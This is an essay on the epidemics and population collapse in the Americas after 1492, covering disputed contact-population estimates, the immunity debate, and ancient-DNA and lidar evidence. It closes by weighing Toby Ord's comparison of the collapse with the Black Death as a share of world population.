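# The Epidemics in the Americas after 1492 as a Benchmark for Catastrophe in Toby Ord's The Precipice and in AI-Risk Arguments

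## What happened in the Americas after 1492, and what killed people

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity runs a serious risk of existential catastrophe in the coming century. He uses the term for extinction and for any collapse or lock-in that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. To judge how large a disaster civilisation can withstand, Ord examines the worst on record, including the death of most of the Indigenous population of the Americas after 1492.

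Ord calls this disaster the Columbian exchange. Historians use the phrase, coined by Alfred Crosby in 1972, more broadly for the whole transfer of people, plants, animals and diseases between the Old World and the Americas that began with Columbus's voyages. Much of the exchange benefited both sides, as Lovell (2020) points out in *Columbus and Pandemic Contagion*, but epidemic disease did not, and it travelled almost entirely from the Old World to the Americas. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) attribute this imbalance to livestock, because most of these diseases first passed to people from farm animals and the Americas had few domesticated species. They estimate that the population had fallen by about 90% by 1600, though that figure depends on a disputed estimate of the original population.

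### The epidemics, region by region

Hispaniola, the Caribbean island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, suffered first. Lovell follows the historians Juan Gil and Consuelo Varela, who found evidence of smallpox in a little-known report by Columbus and date its arrival to his second voyage, in 1493. Koch and colleagues date the island's first outbreak of disease to 1497. In 1508 a Spanish census counted only 60,000 Indigenous people there. The size of the decline is unknown because estimates of the contact population (the number of people living in a region when Europeans first arrived) range from 60,000 to 8 million. Koch and colleagues describe the census count as an 85% loss from the 4 million that the Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas reported, but a fall from 4 million to 60,000 is a 98.5% loss. An 85% loss would imply a starting population of about 400,000.

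Smallpox reached Mexico with the Spaniards and in 1520 killed 30–50% of the Indigenous population, according to estimates cited by Koch and colleagues. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) puts the number of dead at 5 to 8 million. According to Lovell, disease reached Guatemala five years before the Spaniards did. A Maya chronicle mentions a cough, corrupted blood and yellow urine, but these symptoms are not enough for a diagnosis. In 1524 an outbreak that may have been haemorrhagic smallpox entered the Ecuadorian Andes, where it killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac. Koch and colleagues report that 30–50% of the people in Inca territory died in the late 1520s, but that parts of coastal Peru lost only about 10% at first. This looks more like separate local epidemics than a single wave across the continent.

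More epidemics followed. The geographer Linda Newson, whose work Lovell summarises, counts eighteen in Ecuador alone between the early 1530s and 1618. Smallpox and measles together killed another 30–60% of the people in the former Inca empire between 1585 and 1591.

The deadliest outbreak in Mexico began in 1545. Nahuatl speakers called it cocoliztli, a general word for pestilence. The sick vomited, developed red spots and bled from several parts of the body. Koch and colleagues list an estimate that up to 80% of the population died. Cocoliztli returned in 1576, and Acuna-Soto and colleagues estimate that the two epidemics killed 7 to 17 million people. The disease that killed the most people in Mexico was therefore probably not smallpox, but nobody has established what it was.

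Epidemics reached North America later, as European settlement did. Between 1616 and 1619 an epidemic emptied much of the New England coast. Booss (2019), in *Survival of the Pilgrims*, stresses its narrow geographic range and exceptional mortality, and notes that the microbe remains unidentified. The English captain John Smith had found that coast well populated in 1614, but five years later Thomas Dermer found old plantations with nobody in them. Both reports appear in Jones (2003), *Virgin Soils Revisited*, a critique of the standard explanation for the deaths. In the 1830s malaria killed 87% of the people it struck in the north-west of the present United States, according to figures collected by Koch and colleagues, and in 1837 smallpox devastated the northern Plains. Jones follows the pattern as far as Alaska in 1942 and 1943, where measles, whooping cough and meningitis hit communities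 with little earlier contact. Any comparison with a single pandemic has to account for the fact that the epidemics continued for generations in each region and for more than four centuries across the hemisphere.

### How repeated epidemics compound

Single epidemics seldom kill close to 90% of a population. Koch and colleagues list a quarter dead in Athens in 430 BCE, 30% in Japan in 735, and 30–50% in Europe during the Black Death. They attribute losses of 90% in the Americas to many such epidemics in succession. They count at least eight major diseases (smallpox, influenza, measles, typhus, pneumonia, scarlet fever, malaria and yellow fever) and assume that each killed 30% of the remaining population.

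If eight epidemics in a row each kill 30% of the people still alive, the share of the original population left falls to 70% after the first, 49% after the second and 34% after the third, then to 24, 17, 12, 8 and finally about 6%. In general, if each of *n* epidemics kills a share *m* of those still alive, the surviving share is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which here is 0.7⁸, or 0.058. Koch and colleagues give the loss as 95%; more exactly, it is 94.2%. The first three epidemics cause 66 of every 94 deaths, although each later one kills the same share of those still alive.

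The calculation assumes that nobody is born between epidemics, that every disease reaches every community, and that the diseases come one at a time, so that surviving one doesn't change a person's chance of surviving the next. None of these assumptions held. If a population grew by only 0.5% a year between outbreaks, a century of growth would raise it from 6% to about 9.5% of its original size, and growth of 1% a year would raise it to nearly 16%. Incomplete exposure would also reduce the toll. Overlapping diseases could increase it, since measles suppresses part of the immune system and leaves survivors open to other infections, especially tuberculosis. The list of eight newly arrived diseases is also doubtful, because Jones points to skeletal evidence that pneumonia was in the Americas before Columbus.

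Figures from Mexico allow a rough check on the estimated death tolls. A common estimate puts the population at contact at 20 million. If the smallpox epidemic of 1520 killed 30–50% of them and the cocoliztli epidemic of 1545 killed 80% of the remaining population, between 2 and 2.8 million people would have been left. The first comprehensive census, in 1568, put the population of central Mexico at 2.7 million. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because historians derive both the early population and the death tolls from patchy colonial records, and the calculation ignores births and lesser epidemics.

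The size of a population decline does not by itself show what caused it. Jones observes that a steady decline of 2–3% a year, from a slight excess of deaths over births, would also remove 90% or more of a population in about a century, without any great epidemic. The chronicles rule this out as a full account of Mexico or New England, where people died very fast. For regions without such records, a low count in 1600 fits a series of plagues and a long period of misery equally well.

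### Immunity and its critics

In 1976 Crosby gave the best-known explanation, which is that these were virgin-soil epidemics. A virgin-soil epidemic is an outbreak in a population with no earlier exposure to the disease, so almost everyone is susceptible at once. Crosby called such populations "immunologically almost defenseless". Later writers, most famously Jared Diamond in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, treated this vulnerability as the main reason European expansion succeeded.

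"No immunity" can mean two different things, and the evidence for one is stronger than for the other. The first is a lack of acquired immunity, the protection a person keeps after surviving an infection. In European cities, smallpox and measles circulated constantly. Most people caught them in childhood, when many viral infections are milder, and the adults around a sick child were usually immune. A community that had never met smallpox had no immune adults, so parents and children fell ill together, leaving nobody to fetch water or bring in the harvest. Europeans in Iceland also died in large numbers, so such losses don't require any special weakness in the victims. Iceland's population was too small for smallpox to circulate continuously, and when the virus returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed some 18,000 of about 50,000 people, according to Jones. Koch and colleagues give a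 lower toll of 20–25%.

The other meaning is that centuries of epidemics had bred genetic resistance into Europeans but not into Indigenous Americans. Jones finds little evidence for this. Smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century, so natural selection had little time to act. The geneticist James Neel studied a first outbreak of measles among the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil in 1968 and found high mortality but no sign of innate susceptibility. The immunologist Francis Black later found normal responses to measles and to several vaccines in isolated Amazonian groups. But Indigenous Americans vary less than other populations in the genes that help the immune system recognise infection, and Black proposed that a virus that has adapted to one host may therefore already be suited to the next. This is plausible, but Koch and colleagues, who think the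 epidemics were the main cause of death, accept that nobody has shown that genetic differences affected how severe the epidemics were.

The more recent paper *Ancient genomes reveal insights into ritual life at Chichén Itzá* compares the genomes of 64 children from a mass burial at the Maya city with those of 68 present-day Maya from a nearby town, and reports that the frequencies of some immunity genes have shifted. Selection by colonial epidemics could have caused the shift. If it did, some Maya carried genes that helped them survive, but this would not show that the Maya as a whole were worse equipped than the Spaniards.

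Critics of the virgin-soil account emphasise how colonisation harmed people's living conditions. Hunger is the clearest example. A lack of protein weakens the immune response, a lack of vitamin A raises mortality from measles, and each illness makes a patient's malnutrition worse. Jones also objects that acquired immunity protects only against certain infections. Influenza changes from year to year, and people can get pneumonia and diarrhoea repeatedly. If these diseases caused the most deaths, as they do in many poor societies, the Spaniards' childhood infections would have given them little advantage.

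Death rates also differed between neighbouring populations. The Peruvian region of Huamanga lost only 20% of its people between 1532 and 1570, while much of Peru lost a far larger share. The Maya of Lamanai, under close Spanish control, died at higher rates than the more isolated Maya of Tipu. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem that colonial rule raised the death toll, because isolated populations were also less exposed to viruses. The Mandan of the northern Plains are a clearer example of living conditions making an epidemic worse. When smallpox reached them in 1837, they had been short of food since the winter, and cold rain had confined them to crowded lodges.

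The demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, in *Conquest* (2008), and the historian Andrés Reséndez, in *The Other Slavery* (2016), rest much of their case on Hispaniola. The Spaniards there took people from their fields to dig for gold, which broke up families and reduced births. On the usual dating, smallpox reached the island only in 1518, when most of the population had already gone. Lovell and Koch and colleagues cite evidence of disease in the 1490s, but the word for smallpox in a report by Columbus does not show how many people it killed. Hispaniola remains the best evidence for the view that forced labour came first. For North America, *Beyond Germs* (2015) makes a similar argument about war, displacement and captivity. One of its editors, Paul Kelton, argues that the English trade in Indigenous slaves carried smallpox through the Southeast and left people crowded and hungry when it arrived.

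Mexico in 1520 is much harder for the critics to explain. Lovell quotes a Nahua account of the smallpox in the Aztec capital, in which many of the sick "just died of hunger" because there was no one to look after them. This supports the view that care and food decided who lived, but the account places the sickness at about the time the Spaniards had fled the city. The hunger came from the epidemic itself, which had put everyone in bed at once, as would be expected if people lacked acquired immunity. The early deaths in Guatemala and the Andes, before any Spaniard had arrived to rule, are further evidence against the critics. Jones concedes that with so many accounts of appalling epidemics it is impossible not to give infectious disease "a dominant role".

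Crosby and Jones disagree less than the labels suggest. Crosby's 1976 article played down genetic weakness and ended by stressing the environment, and Jones mainly criticizes writers who kept the phrase "virgin soil" but dropped the rest of Crosby's argument. Some of the remaining dispute is about how to count deaths. Suppose smallpox would kill 30 in every 100 people in a village with food and nurses, but kills 50 in a village that has just lost its fields. The extra 20 died of both smallpox and the loss of their fields. A historian who counts by immediate cause will attribute all 50 deaths to disease. One who counts the deaths that the colonists could have prevented will say at least 20. Better data would not make them agree, so percentages for "disease" and "violence" that add up to 100 deserve suspicion.

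### What ruins and teeth add

Written sources quickly become scarce away from the Spanish centres, and archaeologists have tried to fill the gap. Liebmann and colleagues (2016), in *Native American depopulation, reforestation, and fire regimes in the Southwest United States*, studied the Jemez Province of New Mexico, the home of a Pueblo people. They mapped the ruins of 18 villages with lidar, a method of measuring the ground by laser from the air, and devised a formula to estimate the number of residents from the size of the buildings. They used tree rings in the surviving wood to date when people had stopped living at each site. The population fell by 87%, from about 6,500 to fewer than 900 according to the Harvard Gazette (2016).

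Europeans first came to the region in 1539, but the population collapsed between 1620 and 1680, nearly a century after first contact. (Koch and colleagues cite the same study for an 87% loss "within 100 years after contact", which hides the delay.) So in this province brief encounters with Spaniards did not set off a catastrophe, and no plague from Mexico emptied the villages before the Spaniards arrived. Liebmann, in the Harvard Gazette, attributes the deaths to disease that took hold only after 1620. The method alone cannot establish the cause, because rooms and tree rings show only where people lived and when they stopped living there, and a family that moved away leaves the same trace as one that died. The history of the Jemez is evidence against a single epidemic that spread across the whole continent in the sixteenth century. But they were only a few thousand people in dry country,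 so we can infer little from their case about the crowded valleys of Mexico.

Vågene, Herbig and colleagues (2018) looked for the cause of cocoliztli in the teeth of 24 people buried at Teposcolula-Yucundaa, in the southern Mexican state of Oaxaca, the only known cemetery with a historical link to the epidemic of 1545. For comparison, they also tested soil from the site and teeth from five people who had died there before contact. They sequenced the DNA inside the teeth and compared it with 6,247 complete bacterial genomes, without deciding in advance which germ to look for. Ten of the 24 had *Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C, a bacterium that causes enteric fever, an illness related to typhoid. The five earlier burials and the soil had none. The bacterial DNA showed chemical damage typical of ancient DNA. Because it came from the pulp of the teeth, the bacteria had probably been in the blood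 when these people died.

That establishes that some victims had enteric fever, but not that it caused the epidemic. Kirsten Bos, one of the team, said in *500 years later, scientists finger germ behind Mexican 'pestilence'* (2018), a report by the news agency AFP, that they could not be certain. Five earlier burials are too few to rule out the bacterium's presence before the Spaniards came. If one person in ten had carried it then, all five teeth would still test negative 59% of the time. Vågene and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude an earlier presence. A genome from Norway of about 1200 shows that the bacterium was in Europe before Columbus, as it must have been if Europeans brought it to the Americas. *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona (Spain)* also reports the lineage in one of two soldiers, although by 1652 it could have crossed the Atlantic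 in either direction.

Vågene and colleagues could not test the main rival explanation. Acuna-Soto and colleagues argue that cocoliztli was a haemorrhagic fever native to Mexico, which rodents passed to people and extreme drought made worse; their tree-ring records show the drought. The viruses that cause such fevers carry their genes as RNA, and Vågene and colleagues could search only for bacteria and DNA viruses. A later study of colonial-era remains, *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico*, still describes the cause as unknown. If the native-fever hypothesis is right, Mexico's deadliest epidemics did not come from Europe, and imported germs do not explain several million of the deaths. Colonial rule could have contributed to the epidemics under either explanation. Enteric fever spreads through dirty food and water, and Vågene and colleagues point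 out that the Spaniards were then forcing scattered communities into new towns, during a drought.

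## How many people died

Nobody counted the people of the Americas in 1492. Historians know somewhat more about the survivors a century later, so they estimate the death toll by subtracting the population in about 1600 from the population in 1492. Koch and colleagues put the survivors at 6 million. With that number fixed, the estimated toll depends on the 1492 population, for which published estimates differ more than tenfold. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber arrived at about 8.4 million in 1939. Many later writers used about 40 million, a figure from a 1967 literature review by the economist Colin Clark. The geographer William Denevan estimated 54 million in 1992, and the anthropologist Henry Dobyns went as high as 112 million.

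| Source of the estimate | People in 1492 (millions) | Decline, if 6 million were left (millions) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroeber | 8.4 | 2.4 | 29% |
| Clark | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Denevan | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Koch and colleagues | 60.5 | 54.5 | 90% |
| Dobyns | 112 | 106 | 95% |

The share of the population lost varies much less between estimates than the number of people lost. Replacing Denevan's estimate with Dobyns's more than doubles the decline but raises the share lost only from 89% to 95%. If the contact population was at least 40 million and 6 million survived, the loss was at least 85%.

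The drop in population between 1492 and 1600 is also not quite the same as the number of deaths. It includes births that never took place, and it leaves out people who were born and died between those dates, such as a child born in 1510 who died of smallpox in 1520.

### Estimating a population that nobody counted

The oldest method is to start from a colonial census and work backwards. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) describes how this worked for England. Historians started from the reliable census of 1841 and worked back to 1541 by adding deaths and subtracting births, for which they had good evidence. No such series of births and deaths exists for the sixteenth-century Americas, so historians using this method there have to assume a death rate, which is the figure in dispute.

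Kroeber and the Venezuelan scholar Ángel Rosenblat largely avoided the problem by treating early counts as if they described the population at contact. For North America, Kroeber added up figures recorded for individual tribes between 1600 and the mid-nineteenth century and reached about 900,000. Such totals are too low if epidemics struck before anyone counted, as they certainly did in Mexico and Peru.

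Tribute lists provide a less direct estimate. The historian Woodrow Borah and the physiologist Sherburne Cook used them to estimate that 25.3 million people lived in central Mexico in 1519, which would have made it one of the most densely settled places on earth. The calculation converts the goods on a list into money, divides by the average payment per household, multiplies by the average household size, and adds the people who were exempt. Each step requires a number that isn't in the lists. If four multipliers could each be too high or too low by a factor of 1.4, the highest answer would be nearly fifteen times the lowest. R. A. Zambardino redid the estimate in 1980 to include its uncertainties and got a range of 2.2 to 28 million. The low end can't be right, because there were still 2.7 million people there in the census of 1568, but the high end is harder to rule out.

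Dobyns relied on depopulation ratios, which divide the population at contact by the population at its later low point. A ratio of 20 to 1 means a loss of 95%. He took ratios from Mexico, where the records are best, and applied them elsewhere. His estimate for Central America used little other data. Its range of 10.8 to 13.5 million is exactly 20 to 25 times the low point, which he put at 540,000 people in 1650. Most other estimates for Central America lie between 4.75 and 6 million. The weak assumption is that every region suffered as badly as central Mexico, although death rates differed greatly even between neighbouring districts.

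Other researchers estimate the population from how many people the land could have fed. Dobyns used this approach in 1983 to reach 18 million for North America, the highest estimate for that region, and critics objected to his assumptions about how people there got their food. Carrying capacity is at best an upper limit, and people may live well below it for centuries because of war, drought or choice.

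Archaeologists estimate populations by counting houses, sites or patches of soil that people had enriched, and then scaling up. When they count houses, they have to decide how many were occupied at the same time. In 1937 Oliver and Edith Ricketson estimated that Yucatán alone had 13.3 million people if one house in four was occupied, and 53.3 million if all of them were. In Amazonia, researchers extrapolate from well-studied riverbanks to other places with similar soils, and their totals run from about 5 to 20 million, depending on how far they think those soils extend. Archaeologists also tend to dig in places that are easy to reach, and nobody knows how typical those places are.

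### The high counters and the low counters

High and low estimates differ partly because scholars disagree about how far to trust Spanish witnesses. Koch and three co-authors point out in *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (The World, 2019) that early colonists had a motive to exaggerate, because populous lands impressed their sponsors at home. Las Casas had a different motive. He wanted the Crown to protect the surviving Indigenous people, and a huge original population made the destruction look worse. But scholars who rejected these reports relied instead on counts made after the epidemics, which are too low for the reasons already given.

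The historian David Henige has made the most sustained attack on the high figures. In 1978 he criticised Cook and Borah's estimate that 8 million people had lived on Hispaniola. They had assumed a ratio of workers to total population, assumed that numbers fell along a logarithmic curve between 1492 and 1496, and relied on a disputed tribute count from 1496. His book *Numbers from Nowhere* (1998) extended the criticism to the hemisphere. Sean Manning, a historian of the ancient world, summarises Henige's argument in *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025), on the blog Book and Sword. According to this summary, most estimates begin with a figure in a traveller's account or a colonial record, which the writer had sometimes taken from another story. Later scholars then multiply and divide it until the result seems plausible to them. Henige's objection is strongest against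 precise totals. It doesn't establish that the true number was small, because finding flaws in the evidence for 25 million people in central Mexico doesn't support an estimate of 5 million.

Low estimates can be circular too. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) became a standard source for economists, had to choose between about 5 million people in Mexico and more than 30 million. According to Manning, they chose the low figure partly because a fall from 30 million would have been so steep as to be an "improbability". Dobyns, by contrast, assumed a catastrophic loss and inferred a large population from it. Both arguments start from an opinion about the death rate, so the resulting populations can't serve as independent evidence of how many people died.

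### Sixty million, by pooling

Koch and colleagues tried to get past the dispute by collecting 119 published estimates for seven regions and including them all, without judging their quality. They give the range for each region and, for most, say where the estimates cluster.

| Region | Number of estimates | Full range (millions) | Usual or recent estimates (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean | 18 | 0.06–8 | 0.3–0.5 |
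| Mexico | 17 | under 3 to over 52 | about 20 |
| Central America | 23 | 0.8–13.5 | 4.75–6 |
| Inca territory | 26 | 4.1–43.8 | about 20 |
| Amazonia | 20 | 1–20 | 8–20 |
| United States and Canada | 9 | 0.9–18 | 2.8–5.7 |
| Rest of South America | 6 | 1.2–3.1 | none given |

They then added up every possible combination of one estimate per region. The median total was 60.5 million, and the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the totals, was 44.8 to 78.2 million. A second calculation, using randomly drawn combinations, gave 64.1 million. Mexico and the Inca territory account for about 40 million of the 60 million, so a serious error in either would change the total more than removing the Caribbean and North America entirely.

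They could not estimate the loss in the same way, because they found only seven published regional figures for the population or the death rate between 1600 and 1650, and none for Amazonia. So they took the median of five estimates for the whole hemisphere in 1600, which was 6 million, and subtracted it from 60.5 million. This gives 54.5 million deaths, or 90% of the population. The paper's highlights, reproduced in New Savanna's *The origins of the Anthropcene and of the modern world* (2019), give 56 million instead. Many people quote that number, and it differs from 54.5 million by much less than the uncertainty in either figure.

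Koch and colleagues give a range of 87% to 92% for the 90% figure. The range is narrow because they varied the starting population but held the number of survivors at 6 million. Published estimates of the low point run from 4.5 to 14.4 million, though some refer to dates as late as 1700. With a starting population of 60.5 million, these estimates imply losses of 76% to 93%. The five estimates behind the 6 million are also not all independent. One comes from McEvedy and Jones and another from HYDE, a database of past population and land use that, Guinnane notes, draws on McEvedy and Jones.

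More broadly, Guinnane complains that economists treat such figures as data when they are often little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones gave many countries identical growth rates, and sometimes inferred a population from their impression of the local economy. Guinnane does report some progress on the Americas. Early twentieth-century estimates for the land north of Mexico City ranged from 1.2 to 18 million, and later work has cut the upper end to 6.1 million. But he writes that the remaining disagreement does not "reflect a lack of research".

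Manning applies a similar criticism directly to Koch and colleagues. A population estimate can only go so low, because some people were certainly there, but it has no upper limit, so a few scholars with bold imaginations can pull up any average. Koch and colleagues used the median, which normally protects against this, but much less so once several regions are added together. Suppose two regions each have three published estimates, of 2, 5 and 20 million. The two medians add up to 10 million, but pairing every estimate for one region with every estimate for the other gives nine totals with a median of 22 million, because five of the nine include at least one of the high estimates. In five of the seven real regions, the highest estimate is more than twice the usual one. The method therefore leans upwards, though this doesn't prove that 60.5 million is too high, since the usual estimates could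 themselves be low.

Manning also objects to averaging population estimates that rest on rival theories. Some archaeologists think that people farmed large parts of Amazonia in 1492, while others think that most of them hunted, fished and kept a few gardens. If one of these views is right, an average of the two estimates is almost certainly wrong.

The range of 44.8 to 78.2 million is also too narrow, because it treats the errors in different regions as unrelated when they tend to go in the same direction. Combining the estimates freely often pairs an overestimate for Mexico with an underestimate for Peru, and the two cancel out. But Rosenblat's low figures appear in six of the seven regions, and Dobyns applied his high ratios wherever he could. If ignoring early epidemics made Rosenblat's figure for Mexico too low, it made his figure for Peru too low as well.

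Even if the errors were unrelated, an interquartile range leaves out half of the possibilities. A roughly lognormal curve fitted to it gives a 95% range of about 25 to 135 million people for the contact population. With 6 million survivors, the decline would be between 19 and 129 million. Manning regards the contact population as disputed within a factor of twenty. That seems too pessimistic, because it gives full weight to totals such as Kroeber's, which rest on counts made after the epidemics and are the least defensible. Still, 54.5 million is best read as the middle of the published guesses, and a toll of 35 million would surprise few specialists.

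### New ruins under the forest

Recent lidar surveys have raised several estimates of ancient populations. *Over 20,000 precolonial earthworks in the Southwest Amazonia* (2026) describes 4,430 kilometres of survey flights over forest that had hidden almost everything beneath it. It concludes that this one area holds as many earthworks as earlier researchers had estimated for all of Amazonia, and that 1.25 to 3 million people lived there. Some older population estimates for all of Amazonia were no higher. Farther north, a team that estimated the Maya population at 11 million in 2018 raised its estimate to 16 million in 2025, according to Live Science's *Maya civilization had 16 million people at peak, new study finds*.

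These people lived much too early to be added to the total for 1492. The Amazonian estimate is for the years 100 to 300, and the culture that built the earthworks had ended by about 850, as Henderson (2026) reports in *'Simply astonishing'*. The Maya figure is for the years 600 to 900, before many of the great cities emptied. *Constraining the population size estimates of the pre-Columbian Casarabe Culture* (Hirst, Singarayer and colleagues, 2025) covers a mound-building society in the Bolivian lowlands that lasted from 400 to 1400, which is closer but still ends about a century before Columbus. Koch and colleagues made a doubtful comparison across periods when they described Dobyns's figure for Central America as similar to the 2018 estimate for the Maya.

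The surveys show that these environments could support large populations, which removes one of the main arguments for very low numbers in Amazonia, but they don't establish that such populations were still there in 1492. Further north, numbers may already have fallen by then. Baldwin's *New Study Traces Indigenous Population Shifts in North America Before Europeans* describes research in which Indigenous populations rose and fell repeatedly and peaked before Europeans arrived. A count of ruins without good dates would add together people who lived centuries apart.

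### What DNA can and cannot count

Genetic evidence doesn't depend on records kept by friars or tax collectors, but geneticists use it to estimate effective population size. This is the size of an idealised population, in which everyone mates at random and has the same chance of leaving children, that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate as the real one. It is usually well below the number of people alive, because real populations include children, old people and adults who never have children, and some families are much larger than others.

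*A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean* (Fernandes, Sirak and colleagues, 2020) used ancient DNA to test the high counts for Hispaniola. The team sequenced DNA from 174 ancient people and added earlier data from 89 more. Two people who share a recent ancestor also share long unbroken stretches of DNA, which get shorter with each generation, and such pairs are common in a small population. The team compared the X chromosomes of men from different parts of Hispaniola and Puerto Rico, and found enough long shared stretches to imply an effective population size of 3,082 for the two islands together, with a 95% range of 1,530 to 8,150. They also found 19 pairs of distant cousins who had lived on different islands.

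In humans, the total population is typically three to ten times the effective size. The central estimate implies about 9,000 to 31,000 people, and combining the highest values gives about 82,000. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that estimates in the hundreds of thousands or millions are too large. *Haplotype-based inference of recent effective population size* (2023) reanalyzed DNA from 71 ancient Caribbean people with another method and found roughly similar recent effective sizes. Most of the DNA was not new, so this is a check on the method more than on the sample.

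These results are very hard to reconcile with Las Casas's 4 million. They also fit poorly with the much lower count in the 1508 census, which was 60,000 people on Hispaniola alone. To match the census, the headcount would have to be about twenty times the effective size in the central genetic estimate, and more after adding the deaths before 1508 and the people of Puerto Rico. The census could be wrong. The genetic estimate could also be too low for 1492, because it averages over roughly the twenty generations before the sampled people lived, and a population that had grown quickly near the end of that period would look smaller than it was. Either way, the hemisphere's total hardly changes, since the usual Caribbean estimates make up less than 1% of it. The results matter more for whether the high counters were right to trust early Spanish reports.

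*Native Americans experienced a strong population bottleneck coincident with European contact* (O'Fallon and Fehren-Schmitz, 2011) found that the effective number of women across the Americas fell by about half about 500 years ago. The study covers only women because it used mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers. According to Science News' *DNA highlights Native American die-off*, the population recovered within 200 to 300 years, and O'Fallon estimates that it had fallen from several million people to about half that number. A fall of about half seems to contradict a loss of 90%.

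Part of the difference may come from averaging. Over several generations, the effective size is close to the harmonic mean of the sizes in each, which gives extra weight to the generations when the population was small but still understates a brief crash. If a population of 100,000 falls to 10,000 for one generation in ten and then recovers, its effective size over the ten generations is 10 ÷ (9/100,000 + 1/10,000), or about 53,000, so a 90% crash would look like a loss of about half. This explanation only works if the crash was short. If the population stayed at 10,000 for five of the ten generations, the average would be about 18,000, a fall of more than 80%, and in much of the Americas numbers stayed low for more than a century.

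The ancient DNA that O'Fallon and Fehren-Schmitz used was between 800 and 5,000 years old, so none of it came from people alive around 1492. Their evidence for the contraction comes mainly from 137 living people, which leaves out peoples who died out entirely. The geneticist Phillip Endicott told Science News that he was also worried about contamination of the ancient samples. The study is good independent evidence that a collapse happened, but it does little to show that the collapse was only 50%.

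Other genetic studies give very different estimates of the size of the collapse. *Reconstructing Native American Migrations from Whole-Genome and Whole-Exome Data* (2013) found no sign of a contraction in the frequencies of gene variants. A short collapse could leave little trace there, because a population loses only about 1/(2*N*) of its genetic diversity per generation, where *N* is its effective size. Even five generations at 10,000 would remove only 0.025%. *A time transect of exomes from a Native American population* compared people on the Northwest Coast from before and after contact and inferred a fall of 57%. The review *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (2022) dates that fall to about 175 years ago, which fits the smallpox epidemics of the nineteenth century rather than those of the sixteenth.

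The largest fall appears in southern Mexico. *The Legacy of Infectious Disease Exposure on the Genomic Diversity of Indigenous Southern Mexicans* studied 33 people and estimated that the effective size fell 95%, from a peak of 94,100 to 4,800. That is close to what the high counters would expect, but the peak came about a thousand years ago and the low point only about two hundred years ago, so some of the decline may be unrelated to the conquest. The range for the peak is also very wide, from 36,700 to 210,000. Even a precise figure would not convert directly into a number of deaths, because the ratio between headcount and effective size can change when whole villages die and the survivors marry within a few remaining communities.

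## What Ord infers from the episode, and whether it was the worst

Ord takes no side in the dispute over how many people lived in the Americas at contact. In his passage on past pandemics, which the Guardian printed as an extract in March 2020, he does not rule out a population loss of more than 90% there over the century after 1492. He writes that the Columbian exchange may have killed as many as 10% of the world's people, which is an upper limit rather than a best guess. He estimates that the plague of Justinian, which struck the Mediterranean in 541, killed about 3% of the world's people in three years, the Black Death 5–14% in six years, and the 1918 influenza 3–6%. He says the Black Death "may have been the greatest catastrophe".

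He was just as cautious in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He put the death toll at very roughly a tenth of the world's population for the Black Death and up to about a tenth for the Americas, and added that war and occupation make it hard to say how many people disease killed in the Americas. The host, Robert Wiblin, makes a stronger claim on the interview's page. In a list of striking facts from the book, he calls the passage of European diseases to the Americas the worst pandemic to date, which a reader could easily take for Ord's view.

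In a 2019 article for The Conversation, republished by The World and Informed Comment (2019), Koch and three co-authors do rank the Americas first, calling the deaths there "the largest human mortality event in proportion to the global population". They put the toll at 56 million, around 10% of humanity, and second in absolute numbers only to the Second World War. Denevan had been more careful, writing of "possibly the greatest demographic disaster in the history of the world", a line that Elizabeth Kolbert quoted in her 2020 New Yorker article *Pandemics and the Shape of Human History*.

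The Conversation article doesn't say what share of the world's population the Black Death killed, so it never makes the comparison its ranking depends on. It mentions only a 30% loss in Europe, the bottom of the 30–50% range in Koch and colleagues' own paper. Ranking the American epidemics second in absolute number of deaths is also doubtful, because Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) puts the 1918 influenza at 50 to 100 million deaths.

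### The share of the world's people

If the Americas had *N* million people at contact and 6 million in 1600, and the rest of the world had *R* million, the decline as a share of world population is (*N* − 6) / (*R* + *N*).

A reasonable value for *R* is 400. McEvedy and Jones put the world's population in 1500 at 425 million, with 14 million of them in the Americas, which leaves about 410 million elsewhere. The demographer Jean-Noël Biraben estimated a higher world total, 461 million, but put about 40 million people in the Americas, so his figure for the rest of the world is nearly the same. Koch and his co-authors must have used a larger number, because 56 million is 10% of 560 million, which implies about 500 million people outside the Americas.

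| Contact population (millions) | Decline (millions) | World share if *R* = 400 | World share if *R* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| 44.8 | 38.8 | 8.7% | 7.1% |
| 60.5 | 54.5 | 11.8% | 9.7% |
| 78.2 | 72.2 | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| 112 | 106 | 20.7% | 17.3% |

The three middle rows are the median and quartiles that Koch and colleagues calculated. With *R* at 400, their median puts the Americas above Ord's ceiling of 10% but inside his range for the Black Death. The Americas exceed the top of that range, 14%, only if the contact population was above about 72 million, or 88 million if *R* is 500. If the Black Death killed a tenth of the world, those thresholds fall to 51 million and 62 million.

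The odds are therefore close. Suppose that the Black Death's share is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5% and 14%, and that the contact population follows the lognormal curve fitted earlier to the estimates of Koch and colleagues. The share for the Americas is then larger about two times in three if *R* is 400, and little more than half the time if *R* is 500. These odds may be too high, because the pooling method behind the curve tends to overestimate the population.

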